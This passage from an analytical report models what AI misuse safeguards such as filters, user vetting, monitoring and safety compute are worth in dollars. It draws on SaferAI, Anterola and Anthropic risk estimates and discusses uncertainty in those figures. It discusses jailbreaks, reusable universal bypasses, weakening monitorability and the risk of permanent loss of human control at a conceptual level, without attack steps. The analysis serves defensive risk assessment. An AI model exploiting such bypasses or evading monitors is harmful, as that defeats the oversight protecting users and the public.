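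Another assumption is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. The invented example breaks it to keep the numbers simple. The assumption seems reasonable for biological weapons, which Anthropic expects to take months, but Anthropic can't confidently rule out that a novice could get a useful plan from a single session.

The last assumption, that attempts are independent, affects losses in the worst years but not expected harm. If each of ten attempts has a 0.5% chance of success and would cause $100 million in harm if it succeeded, expected harm is $5 million whether or not the attempts are connected. If they are independent, the expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years is about $111 million. If they all succeed or fail together, the extreme case of one failure affecting many attempts, it is $500 million.

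### Related methods in 2026

SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a broader six-step approach that can use red-team results, uplift trials and incident reports as evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies that approach to decide how much risk a developer should accept under different release conditions. It offers a calibrated model for cyberattacks but finds the evidence on biological misuse too limited to support a numerical minimum. That lack of evidence is also a problem for Clymer and colleagues' model, which best suits misuse that is slow and needs many answers, such as making a biological weapon.

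Anthropic's *Risk Report* uses similar reasoning but does not calculate expected harm. The company assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and expects highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

The invented example can show what such a forecast might mean in money. Suppose attackers could use the assistant only on days when a jailbreak was public. Ten days of work would then take 50 days if a jailbreak was public one day in five, and 100 days if it was one day in ten. If attackers kept giving up at the same rate, expected harm would be $5 million in the first case and about $0.5 million in the second. That rate is a guess about how long a few determined people would persist, and a red team can't measure it.

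For cyber misuse, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale instead. It scores each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. The total score puts the jailbreak in one of five bands, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale can help a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, but like a risk matrix, it doesn't show whether a fix is worth its cost.

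### What a return calculation still needs

Clymer and colleagues built their model to check whether risk is below a threshold, so they didn't need to include the cost of safeguards, but a return calculation must include it. If the safeguards in the example cost $5 million a year, their net benefit would be $20 million a year and the return on control would be 400%. If they cost $30 million, there would be a net loss of $5 million a year. The threshold test would give the same answer in both cases. Once a developer has passed, the test also gives it no reason to buy another safeguard, even one that costs $1 million and avoids $3 million of harm.

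A second difficulty is that overstating risk, a sensible precaution when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, can bias the estimate of a safeguard's value in either direction. A red team more skilled than real attackers gets past the safeguards sooner, so they look less valuable. Overestimating the number of attempts makes them look more valuable, because there seems to be more harm to prevent. To compare safeguards by their return, a developer needs its best estimate of each input, along with a range.

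The model also produces only an average. D is the expected damage from a success, so $100 million could mean that every success costs that much, or that one in a hundred costs $10 billion and the rest cost nothing. The sudden-failure simulation has the same limitation, because it multiplies the expected number of successes by the same average damage. To draw a loss exceedance curve, an analyst would need distributions for the number of attempts and the damage from a success.

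## What do published AI risk models say safeguards are worth?

In December 2025 SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The models include distributions for the number of attempts and the damage, but they leave out the safeguards that AI developers use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, puts dollar figures on such safeguards. However, Wilber Anterola and his three co-authors assumed how effective each safeguard is, so its dollar value is also an assumption.

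### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. They range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to state agencies stealing secrets. In each one, SaferAI multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack 20 businesses a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success. They make 1,000 attempts a year, and the 50 that succeed cause $100 million of damage. If AI brought in another 150 such groups and doubled every group's chance of success, the damage would rise to $800 million a year.

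SaferAI took its figures for attacks without AI from threat reports and past cases. For attacks with AI, it asked cybersecurity experts to estimate each factor, assuming attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. Nine experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each gave 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others and then revised them.

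For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, Claude's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total harm, in places more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but the gap is a reason not to compare the ransomware scenario's figures with the rest.

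With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two. SaferAI attributes the decreases partly to the ranges Claude gave, which were often narrower than the ranges for attacks without AI and left out some very high values, lowering the average.

SaferAI combines the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. The result shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly harm, not how harm varies from year to year, so it isn't a loss curve even though it looks like one. Suppose experts put the chance of the company's $500 million catastrophe anywhere between 0.5% and 2%. Their estimates of expected annual loss would run from $3.5 million to $11 million, far below the loss of at least $500 million in a year when the catastrophe happened.

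### Where a safeguard would help most

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI suggests using such models to find bottlenecks, the steps that most limit an attack, and aiming safeguards at them. Its ransomware scenario divides an attack into steps and gives each a chance of success, provided the earlier steps have succeeded. Anterola and his co-authors reproduce these figures:

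| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Copying the data out | 85% |
| Doing the damage | 80% |

Multiplying the success probabilities of the individual steps gives the whole attack an 8.4% chance of success. Attackers fail most often when they try to run malicious code. Lowering the success rate of that step by ten percentage points would cut successful attacks by 20%, while the same reduction for data collection would cut them by only 11%.

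A safeguard that stops half of the attackers who reach a step halves the number of successful attacks, whichever step it is. The bottleneck is therefore not always the best place to spend money. Stopping half of the attackers as they collect data might be much cheaper than stopping half of them as they try to run code.

SaferAI also uses Shapley values, a method for dividing a joint result among its causes, to calculate how much each factor contributes to the extra harm from AI. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of the multiple by which it increased. In the invented example, AI multiplied the number of attackers by four and their chance of success by two. The method therefore attributes two-thirds of the extra harm to the increase in attackers and one-third to their higher chance of success.

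These shares show which effects are large, but to value a safeguard, an analyst has to run the model again with that safeguard in place. A safeguard that kept the new groups out would cut harm from $800 million to $200 million, removing 86% of the extra harm. One that kept the chance of success at its old level would cut harm to $400 million, removing 57%. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because each safeguard leaves less harm for the other to remove.

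Across SaferAI's scenarios, no single factor explained most of the extra harm, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. Among the steps of an attack, AI generally helped most with gaining access, running malicious code and doing the damage, though this varied between scenarios. A developer could use this pattern to decide which kinds of request its filters should catch first.

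### What SaferAI's models leave out

SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that their victims' defences stay the same. It justifies the first assumption by arguing that people can still jailbreak even the most advanced models. It suggests that, as safeguards improve, modellers add another factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, because attackers who can't get AI can still attack without it. If safeguards in the invented example left 10% of the AI's effect in place, harm would be the original $100 million plus 10% of the additional $700 million, or $170 million.

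SaferAI also draws the factors independently once it has picked an expert and a level of AI capability. Suppose a year is equally likely to have 100 or 300 successful attacks, and the attacks that year are equally likely to cost $1 million or $3 million each. If the number of attacks and the cost per attack vary independently, expected harm is $400 million. If attacks always cost more in years when there are more of them, expected harm is $500 million.

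Very large losses are another difficulty. SaferAI says that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that experts find it hard to allow for extreme events when they estimate an average. Its damage distributions also have a fixed upper limit. Both problems probably make the estimates too low. For example, a 0.1% chance that an attack causes $10 billion of damage adds $10 million to the average, but an expert thinking about ordinary ransomware could easily overlook that chance. SaferAI recommends modelling the tails separately, and notes that decision makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

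SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact figures, though it thinks they can help set priorities. They seem useful for comparing the steps within one scenario, but less so for comparing scenarios, because Claude's tendency to give lower quantities may not affect all scenarios equally.

### Dollar figures for filtering and vetting

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divide this among ten kinds of attack in five tiers, from low-skilled criminals to states, and choose the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage for each kind so that the total comes to $500 billion. They then estimate how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add if it were open to the public:

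added harm = q × N × P × H

Here N is the number of attempts without AI, q is the number of extra attempts as a share of N, P is the success rate of the extra attempts and H is the damage from each success. For stolen passwords and account takeovers, N is 80 million and AI adds 20% more attempts. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year.

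To compare ways of releasing the model, they multiply each tier's added harm by an "exposure" figure. Public access counts as 1. The table's other two options are public access with safety filters and access only for users the developer has vetted.

| Attackers | Added harm, public access | Multiplier with filters | Added harm | Multiplier with vetting | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (low-skilled) | $26.4 billion | 0.60 | $15.8 billion | 0.001 | $0.03 billion |
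| Tier 2 | $23.3 billion | 0.58 | $13.5 billion | 0.005 | $0.12 billion |
| Tier 3 | $18.0 billion | 0.55 | $9.9 billion | 0.009 | $0.16 billion |
| Tier 4 | $0.2 billion | 0.50 | $0.1 billion | 0.045 | $0.01 billion |
| Tier 5 (states) | under $0.1 billion | 0.45 | under $0.1 billion | 0.090 | under $0.01 billion |
| Total | $67.9 billion | | $39.3 billion | | $0.32 billion |

On these figures, filters avoid $28.6 billion of harm a year and vetting avoids $67.6 billion. But these savings follow directly from the multipliers, which Anterola and colleagues describe as "uncited author priors". With a multiplier of 0.9 in every tier, filters would avoid $6.8 billion a year, and with 0.1 they would avoid $61 billion. The calculation provides no evidence for one of these figures over another, so a developer would learn more about its filters from a week of red-teaming.

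The dollar amounts that the multipliers apply to are also uncertain. The 90% range for the cost of cybercrime is $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result changes in proportion to that cost. At the low end, filters prevent $5.7 billion in losses a year.

Anterola and colleagues also apply the AI success rates only to extra attempts, which assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. If existing attackers in the first three tiers had the same success rates, added harm would rise by another $96.5 billion. They also leave out any help that AI gives defenders, which would reduce the added harm.

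Most of the estimated harm doesn't depend on the model being as capable as Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a weaker model that never completes a simulated attack on a company's network would still add $49.9 billion in harm. If such weaker models were freely available, low-skilled criminals could use them instead, and filters on the stronger model would affect only the remaining $18 billion. With the multiplier of 0.55, the filters would avoid about $8.1 billion, less than a third of the figure the table implies.

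The comparison omits the costs of the safeguards. Restricting a model to vetted users turns away customers, including people with legitimate uses. Suppose the resulting losses were $10 billion a year higher than with filters. Moving from filters to vetting would then have a net benefit of about $29 billion on the central figures, but a net loss of about $2 billion if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year.

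The figures are also single estimates of average harm, because Anterola and colleagues left simulation for later work. Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes in the two lowest tiers. The most damaging attacks, at $3 billion or more each, add almost nothing. Under the model's inputs, AI with public access would add one such attack about every 380 years. Vetting removes 99.5% of average harm but only 91% of these attacks, since Anterola and colleagues expect that state agents could pass as legitimate users. A buyer who cared mainly about tail loss would therefore value vetting less than the reduction in average harm implies. But Anterola and colleagues did not try to estimate the tail carefully, and they deliberately kept the inputs for the top tiers small.

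### Two estimates of one success rate

For skilled criminal groups, the third tier, Anterola and colleagues use a success rate of 60%. This figure comes from UK AI Security Institute tests in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. Multiplying the success probabilities of SaferAI's seven steps gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues treat the two figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave open why they differ sevenfold.

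Using 8.4% lowers added harm under public access from $67.9 billion to $52.4 billion, and the value of filters from $28.6 billion to $21.6 billion. The choice matters much more for safeguards aimed at skilled groups, whose added harm falls from $18 billion to $2.5 billion.

Neither figure is a good measure of real attacks. Ten attempts are so few that the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate in that test runs from about 26% to 88%. An earlier evaluation found three successes in ten. The 8.4% comes from SaferAI's figures for ransomware attacks on small businesses, while the test involved taking over a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues also assume that skilled groups without AI succeed 50% of the time. If 8.4% were right for attempts with AI, either AI would make these groups far less successful or the 50% would be much too high.

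### Working back from a limit on harm

Anterola and colleagues have a more defensible use for the model. They start from a limit on harm and calculate how effective the safeguards would have to be to meet it:

largest acceptable exposure = harm limit ÷ added harm under public access

With a limit of $1 billion a year, the answer is 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5% of the exposure under public access. With a limit of $500 million, it is about 0.7%. The company with two kinds of loss could do the same calculation. If its board wanted to keep expected annual loss to $4 million or less, and incidents already cost $1 million, a safeguard would have to reduce the average cost of catastrophes from $5 million to $3 million. It would need to prevent at least 40% of catastrophes, the share that safeguard B prevents.

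This approach doesn't require anyone to guess how well a safeguard works. It gives a target, and an audit can then measure whether the safeguard meets it. Anterola and colleagues suggest dividing exposure into parts that an auditor could check separately:

exposure = access × capability × speed × missed detection + leakage

Each of the first four terms is a share of what an attacker would have under public access. Leakage covers other routes to the model, such as stealing it. Suppose vetting admits 10% of attackers, filters leave them with 30% of the model's usefulness, nothing slows them down, and monitoring misses 40% of their activity. Without leakage, exposure is 1.2%, which meets the 1.5% target. If leakage adds 0.5 percentage points, exposure rises to 1.7% and exceeds the target. If leakage alone is above 1.5%, better filters can't bring exposure down to the target.

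An auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, jailbreaks succeed and criminals take over legitimate accounts. The audit would also have to cover skilled attackers separately. Even if safeguards shut out everyone in the two lowest tiers, the higher tiers would still add about $18.25 billion of harm, so their exposure would have to fall to about 5.5%, and a test on ordinary users wouldn't show whether it had.

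The target is only as reliable as the estimate of harm used to set it. For a limit of $1 billion, the range for the cost of cybercrime gives targets from 0.7% to 7.4%, so a safeguard that leaves 3% exposure would meet the highest target but not the lowest. The limit is also partly arbitrary, because Anterola and colleagues take it from a California law on damage from a single incident and apply it to a year's harm from many small crimes. Their firmest conclusion is that harm from unrestricted public access would exceed the limit across the entire cost range.

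Like the threshold test that Clymer and colleagues built, a target also can't show whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

### Paying for safety research with computing power

A developer can also reduce risk by moving computing power into safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether to take it from customers or from research that makes models more capable. The downside in either case is the service that customers lose.

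Gan models 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At the start, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability depends on the cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the risk over the whole period:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

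Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later hazard. Taking computing power for it from customers keeps AI advancing on schedule but gives them less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research slows AI's advance, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives but also makes each stage of danger last longer. On balance, in Gan's main case, taking a percentage point from capability research lowers hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers.

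The slower schedule also hurts customers, because better models reach them later. Their loss depends on whether computers freed from capability research can serve them after the 18 months. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of computing power into safety research when safety research's share is already about 15%. A unit of service is the average amount customers would receive in about two and a half weeks at full speed.

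| Source of the computing power | Fall in hazard | Units of service lost | Fall in hazard per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if its computers can later serve customers | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Reducing hazard by 0.033 lowers the probability of catastrophe at that stage by about 1.4 percentage points. The last column is like a return on control, measured in hazard instead of money. Customers are the cheaper source if the freed computers can serve them; otherwise, capability research is. In the main case, the cheaper source changes when customers would end up with about 64% of all computing power.

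The timing of safety research also matters. Suppose customers give up about two months' worth of service over the whole period. If safety research gets a constant share of computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it gets more than a third of all computing power at first and less later, the probability falls to 51%, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger ahead. If the probability starts at 25%, the front-loaded plan lowers it to 14%.

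These results depend on judgements that Gan did not test against evidence. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40%. Gan therefore assumes a large benefit from safety research, as Anterola and colleagues do for filters. The comparison between the two sources is more informative, but it also depends on assumptions. If capability research used more than 64% of computing power at the start, it would be the cheaper source even if all its computers could later serve customers. Gan reports that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that includes free users and some safety work.

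Gan doesn't put a value on avoiding catastrophe, but the results imply a break-even point. The front-loaded plan gives up about two months of service to remove 24 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be worse than losing about nine months of service. The break-even point rises to about a year and a half if the starting risk is 25%, and to about seven years if it is 5%, which the plan lowers to 2.6% in Gan's model. Almost anyone would consider a permanent loss of human control worse than losing seven years of service, so the case for the plan depends mainly on whether safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

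### What a six-week delay is worth

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It said no specific incident had led to the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

The next day the AI Futures Project estimated how long this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

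Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if this rule stayed in place as AI advanced, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These delays are all medians of wide distributions.

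Days of postponement are not yet an amount of harm avoided. If a capability causes a steady amount of harm each year once it arrives, the simplest conversion is:

harm avoided = days postponed ÷ 365 × yearly harm

If these capabilities added $67.9 billion of harm a year, the figure for Mythos Preview under public access, postponing them by two and a half days would avoid about $0.5 billion once. Filters with the multipliers in Anterola and colleagues' table would avoid $28.6 billion every year. This comparison is rough because Lifland's estimate concerns later and more dangerous capabilities than Mythos Preview's, and nobody has measured the filters' effect.

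It also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If better security and alignment reduced that yearly harm by 1%, they would avoid about $0.7 billion a year, more than the postponement avoids in total. To value the delay, a developer would therefore need to estimate how much the extra work improves its safeguards, as well as the cost of releasing the model later.

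## What is a safeguard worth when its effectiveness is uncertain?

Safeguard B avoids $2 million of expected loss a year if it prevents 40% of catastrophes. The company can't directly observe that percentage, and might know only that it lies between 0% and 60%. An analyst can replace this range with its average, which is sometimes harmless. In other cases the average hides most of the danger, and it doesn't show what the company could gain by testing B first.

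### Chance and ignorance

Chance determines whether a catastrophe with a 1% probability happens next year, and engineers call this aleatory uncertainty. They call the company's ignorance of that probability, or of how far B lowers it, epistemic uncertainty. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives the roll of a die as an example of chance. Collecting more data doesn't make the next roll easier to predict, but it would help someone find out whether the die was loaded.

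Much of the uncertainty about AI safeguards comes from limited knowledge of how well they work. Many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, and according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

An ordinary loss simulation covers only chance, because the analyst fixes the inputs and draws the years. SaferAI's simulation of cyberattacks covered only ignorance, because it drew the inputs and calculated an average year from them. A two-level simulation covers both:

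1. Draw one possible effectiveness for the safeguard from the range that experts consider plausible.
2. Keep that effectiveness fixed, simulate 10,000 years and plot the loss curve.
3. Draw another effectiveness and repeat, perhaps 1,000 times.

The outer loop draws a value for the safeguard's effectiveness, and the inner loop simulates years of losses using that value. Together they produce a band of 1,000 loss curves. Each curve shows how much losses vary by chance, and the width of the band shows how uncertain the analyst is about the effectiveness. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024), which describes this method for reactor simulations, calls the band a "probability box".

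Suppose B is equally likely to prevent 60% of catastrophes or none. About half of the curves then show a 0.4% yearly chance of catastrophe and an expected annual loss of $3 million. The other half show a 1% chance and a loss of $6 million. Averaging all the curves gives a 0.7% chance and a loss of $4.5 million, which matches neither case.

The inner loops should all use the same random draws, as the runs with and without a safeguard do. Otherwise, chance error would make the band look too wide.

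### When the average is enough

For next year alone, the company needs only B's average effectiveness. If B is equally likely to prevent 60% of catastrophes or none, the chance of a catastrophe next year is 0.7%. A safeguard certain to prevent 30% would give the same chance and the same expected shortfall.

The average becomes misleading when the company relies on the same safeguard repeatedly. *Taking a Chance with Monte Carlo* (2015), a blog post by the security firm Panaseer, gives the example of a tool against attacks that overload a company's servers. An expert thinks the tool would reduce successful attacks from 10 a year to between 3 and 6. The simulation draws a new value from this range for every simulated year, as if the tool's effectiveness changed from year to year.

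Treating the tool's quality as if it changed every year makes no difference to a single-year forecast, but it would make a ten-year forecast look too certain. The expected ten-year total is 45 attacks whether the quality changes or not. The standard deviation of that total is about 11 if the quality stays the same throughout, but only about 7 if it changes every year, because good and poor years largely cancel. The engineering review *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* observes that analysts still often mix the two kinds of uncertainty, although the theory is well understood.

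### Twenty attempts against one safeguard

The same problem can arise within a single year. Suppose a safeguard faces 20 harmful attempts a year, and each one that passes costs $10 million. On average 10% pass, so the expected loss is $20 million. The table compares three ways this average could arise.

| How attempts pass | Years with no loss | Chance of losing $100 million or more | Expected shortfall, worst 5% of years |
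|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a separate 10% chance | 12% | 0.0007% | $51 million |
| The miss rate is either 1% or 19%, with equal probability | 42% | 0.09% | $70 million |
| With 10% probability, one discovered weakness lets all 20 through | 90% | 10% | $200 million |

The company loses $100 million or more only if at least ten of the 20 attempts get through. If attempts pass independently, the chance of that is about 7 in a million. If one weakness lets all 20 through, the company loses $200 million in one year out of ten. Return on control is the same in all three cases.

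A company with the all-or-nothing safeguard would also have a 59% chance of going five years without a loss. It could then easily conclude from its records that the safeguard was nearly perfect.

The middle row isolates the effect of not knowing the miss rate. Attempts still pass independently at any given rate, but uncertainty about the rate makes a loss of $100 million or more about 120 times as likely as it is with a known rate of 10%. An analyst who drew a new miss rate for every attempt would get the figures in the top row instead.

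Uncertainty about a safeguard's effectiveness can also raise the average loss. Suppose an attacker needs two answers from an AI system and has to get both past the same filter, whose miss rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The miss rate is the same for both answers, so the attacker's chance of success is the average of 1% × 1% and 19% × 19%, or about 1.8%. If the miss rate were drawn separately for each answer, the chance would be 10% × 10%, or 1%.

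*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives a rule for components whose failure rates come from the same data. In each run of the simulation, they must all share one draw of the failure rate, or the analyst will underestimate both the average risk and the uncertainty about it. Drouin and colleagues add that this doesn't account for components that fail together from a common cause, which is the discovered weakness in the table, so the analyst has to model that as well.

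### Why one bypass may defeat an AI safeguard many times

Every user of an AI filter faces the same version of it, so a message that gets past it once will often get past it again. Attackers can also copy the message and share it. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because it works for many different requests. For these reasons, the bottom row of the table is plausible for AI safeguards, though not certain.

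Real safeguards probably fall between the extremes. Some bypasses work only some of the time, and a developer may notice one and fix the weakness behind it. If attempts arrive evenly through the year and the developer fixes the weakness after a month, only one or two will get through, and the average loss will be about $17 million instead of $200 million. Fast repair would do little about independent failures, because there is no single weakness to fix.

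A developer may not know which pattern applies. Drouin and colleagues call this model uncertainty and say that analysts usually deal with it by checking how the results change under different assumptions. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that attempts pass independently and gives the all-or-nothing pattern the remaining 10%. The chance of losing $100 million or more in a year is then about 1%, or 1,400 times the chance if failures were certain to be independent. For this safeguard, the developer would learn more about its worst years by finding out whether bypasses are reusable than by measuring the 10% miss rate more precisely.

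### Break-even effectiveness

A company that doesn't know how well a safeguard works can still calculate how well it would have to work to be worth buying:

break-even effectiveness = yearly cost ÷ (yearly probability of the event × loss from the event)

B costs $1 million a year and catastrophes cost an average of $5 million a year, so B pays for itself if it prevents at least 20% of them. The company may find it easier to judge whether B would prevent more than 20% than to estimate the exact percentage.

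The answer also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If its probability is 0.5% a year instead of 1%, B has to prevent 40% of catastrophes to break even. Below 0.2%, even a perfect version of B would cost more than it saved. A company that cares about tail loss can accept a weaker safeguard. With the weight of 0.0475 derived from European insurance rules, B breaks even if it prevents about 10% of catastrophes.

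Strada and Cimato (2025), in *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, apply this rule to information about attackers, such as their methods and the internet addresses they use. This information stops no attacks by itself, but it helps other safeguards work better. In an example for a financial firm, the information costs $0.4 million a year and a serious breach costs $5.82 million. For the information to be worth its cost, the yearly probability of a breach multiplied by the share of the loss prevented must exceed 6.9%. If the information prevents 20% of the loss, the yearly probability of a breach must be above 34%.

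Strada and Cimato don't take the chance of a breach costing millions of dollars from industry surveys. One survey found that 48% of finance and insurance organisations had experienced a cyberattack in the previous year, but most attacks are not breaches of that size. A firm would make the purchase look much better than it is if it entered 48%, or if it left out the cost of the staff and software needed to act on the information.

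They then simulated the uncertainty about effectiveness, assuming that a well-run programme prevents between 10% and 60% of the loss, most likely 40%. The probability of a positive return for the financial firm depended heavily on the assumed chance of a breach:

| Yearly chance of a breach | Probability of a positive return |
|---|---|
| 20% | 66% |
| 40% | 99% |
| 60% | 100% |

The results for a healthcare organisation were almost the same. These probabilities reflect only uncertainty about the safeguard's effectiveness, because nothing else varies in the simulation. The 66% is the probability that the average saving exceeds the cost, not the probability that the firm will save more than it spends in a particular year. With a 20% chance of a breach, four years out of five would have no breach to prevent, and the firm would spend $0.4 million in each of them without saving anything.

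Strada and Cimato assume the range from 10% to 60%, and say that no independent study gives a general estimate. For a less developed programme, they assume 3% to 28%. At a 20% chance of a breach, the information has to prevent at least 34% of the loss to break even, so the probability of a positive return would drop from 66% to zero under this lower range. The break-even figure is the more useful result because a firm can calculate it without assuming a range.

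### What a test is worth

If B's effectiveness could be above or below the break-even point, the company may gain by testing it before buying. Suppose again that B is equally likely to prevent 60% of catastrophes or none. If it works, it avoids $3 million a year and costs $1 million, for a net benefit of $2 million. If it doesn't, the company loses the $1 million.

- Buying B without a test has an average net benefit of $0.5 million a year.
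- If the company knew whether B worked, it would buy B only in the good case. The average net benefit would be half of $2 million, or $1 million a year.

A perfect test is therefore worth up to $0.5 million for each year that its result stays valid. The whole gain comes from the chance of discovering that B is useless and not buying it.

Real tests make mistakes, so suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not B works. After a good result, there is an 80% chance that B works, and buying it has an average net benefit of $1.4 million. After a bad result, the chance is 20%, and buying B would lose $0.4 million on average, so the company declines. Good and bad results are equally likely, so the average net benefit is $0.7 million a year, and the test is worth $0.2 million. If the test were right two-thirds of the time or less, it would be worth nothing, because even after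 a bad result B would avoid at least as much loss as it cost on average, and the company would have no reason to change its decision.

A test is also worth nothing to a buyer if every plausible value of the safeguard's effectiveness is on the same side of the break-even point. If B prevents either 30% or 50% of catastrophes, the company should buy it either way. Similarly, each attack in Panaseer's example costs about £108,000, so the £100,000 tool saves about £433,000 even if it prevents only four attacks a year. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) makes the related point that two-level simulation can show whether uncertainty about an input matters enough to be worth reducing.

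Buying B and waiting to see what happens can't replace a test. Ten years without a catastrophe would raise the probability that B works only from 50% to 51.5%, because that outcome is almost as likely if B is useless (about 90%) as if it prevents 60% of catastrophes (96%).

### When uncertainty changes the choice but not the loss

Fielder, König and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, asked how much it matters that effectiveness is uncertain when a company chooses from many safeguards. Their test case had 10 safeguards, 13 vulnerabilities and five budgets. For each safeguard, they worked out how thoroughly to apply it against an attacker trying to do as much damage as possible. They then searched by computer for the best combination within each budget. They repeated this with uncertainty levels from 0% to 25%, replacing the single best estimate of each safeguard's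 effectiveness with a range around it.

As uncertainty grew, the chosen combinations of safeguards changed, but expected damage hardly did. With the second-smallest budget, the chosen combination always included safeguards 1 and 3, while the third safeguard changed from 9 to 7 and then to 10. Average expected damage at that budget stayed between 26 and 29 on a scale from 0 to 100. At the largest budget, uncertainty shifted the average by at most 0.4. Across all budgets, the results with and without uncertainty differed by at most one standard deviation.

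A few safeguards prevented most of the damage at every level of uncertainty, and several of the others were nearly interchangeable. A company in this position has little reason to pay for tests, because choosing the worse of two similar safeguards costs it almost nothing.

The result may not carry over to catastrophes. Fielder and colleagues varied each safeguard's effectiveness around its best estimate, so an overestimate for one could offset an underestimate for another. If all the estimates came from optimistic vendors, they would all be too high and the errors would not offset each other. The test case was also small, and they mainly compared average damage, which is identical in all three rows of the table of 20 attempts. In the running example, only B protects the company against the catastrophe. If B turns out to be useless, the company's expected annual loss is $6 million instead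 of $3 million, because no similar safeguard makes up the difference.

### Effectiveness that declines

Even an accurate test describes a safeguard only at the time of the test. Sprinklers wear out at much the same rate whether or not anyone has tested them, but attackers study a safeguard and share what they learn. Strada and Cimato note that lists of malicious internet addresses go out of date quickly because attackers keep changing addresses. AI developers also change the model a safeguard protects, so a result from an earlier version may no longer apply. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

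Suppose the company's catastrophe is a deliberate attack, and B loses 30% of its remaining effectiveness each year.

| | Catastrophes prevented | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40% | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Year 2 | 28% | $1.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Year 3 | 19.6% | $0.98 million | −$0.02 million |

Over three years, B's net benefit is about $1.4 million, but a company that assumed B would stay 40% effective would expect $3 million. By the third year, B's effectiveness has fallen just below the break-even point, so the company should improve it or stop paying for it.

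Maintaining a safeguard can earn a higher return than buying it. If the company could restore B to 40% at the start of the second and third years for $0.3 million each time, it would spend $0.6 million and avoid about $1.6 million of additional expected loss. That is a return of about 170%, compared with 100% for B itself in its first year.

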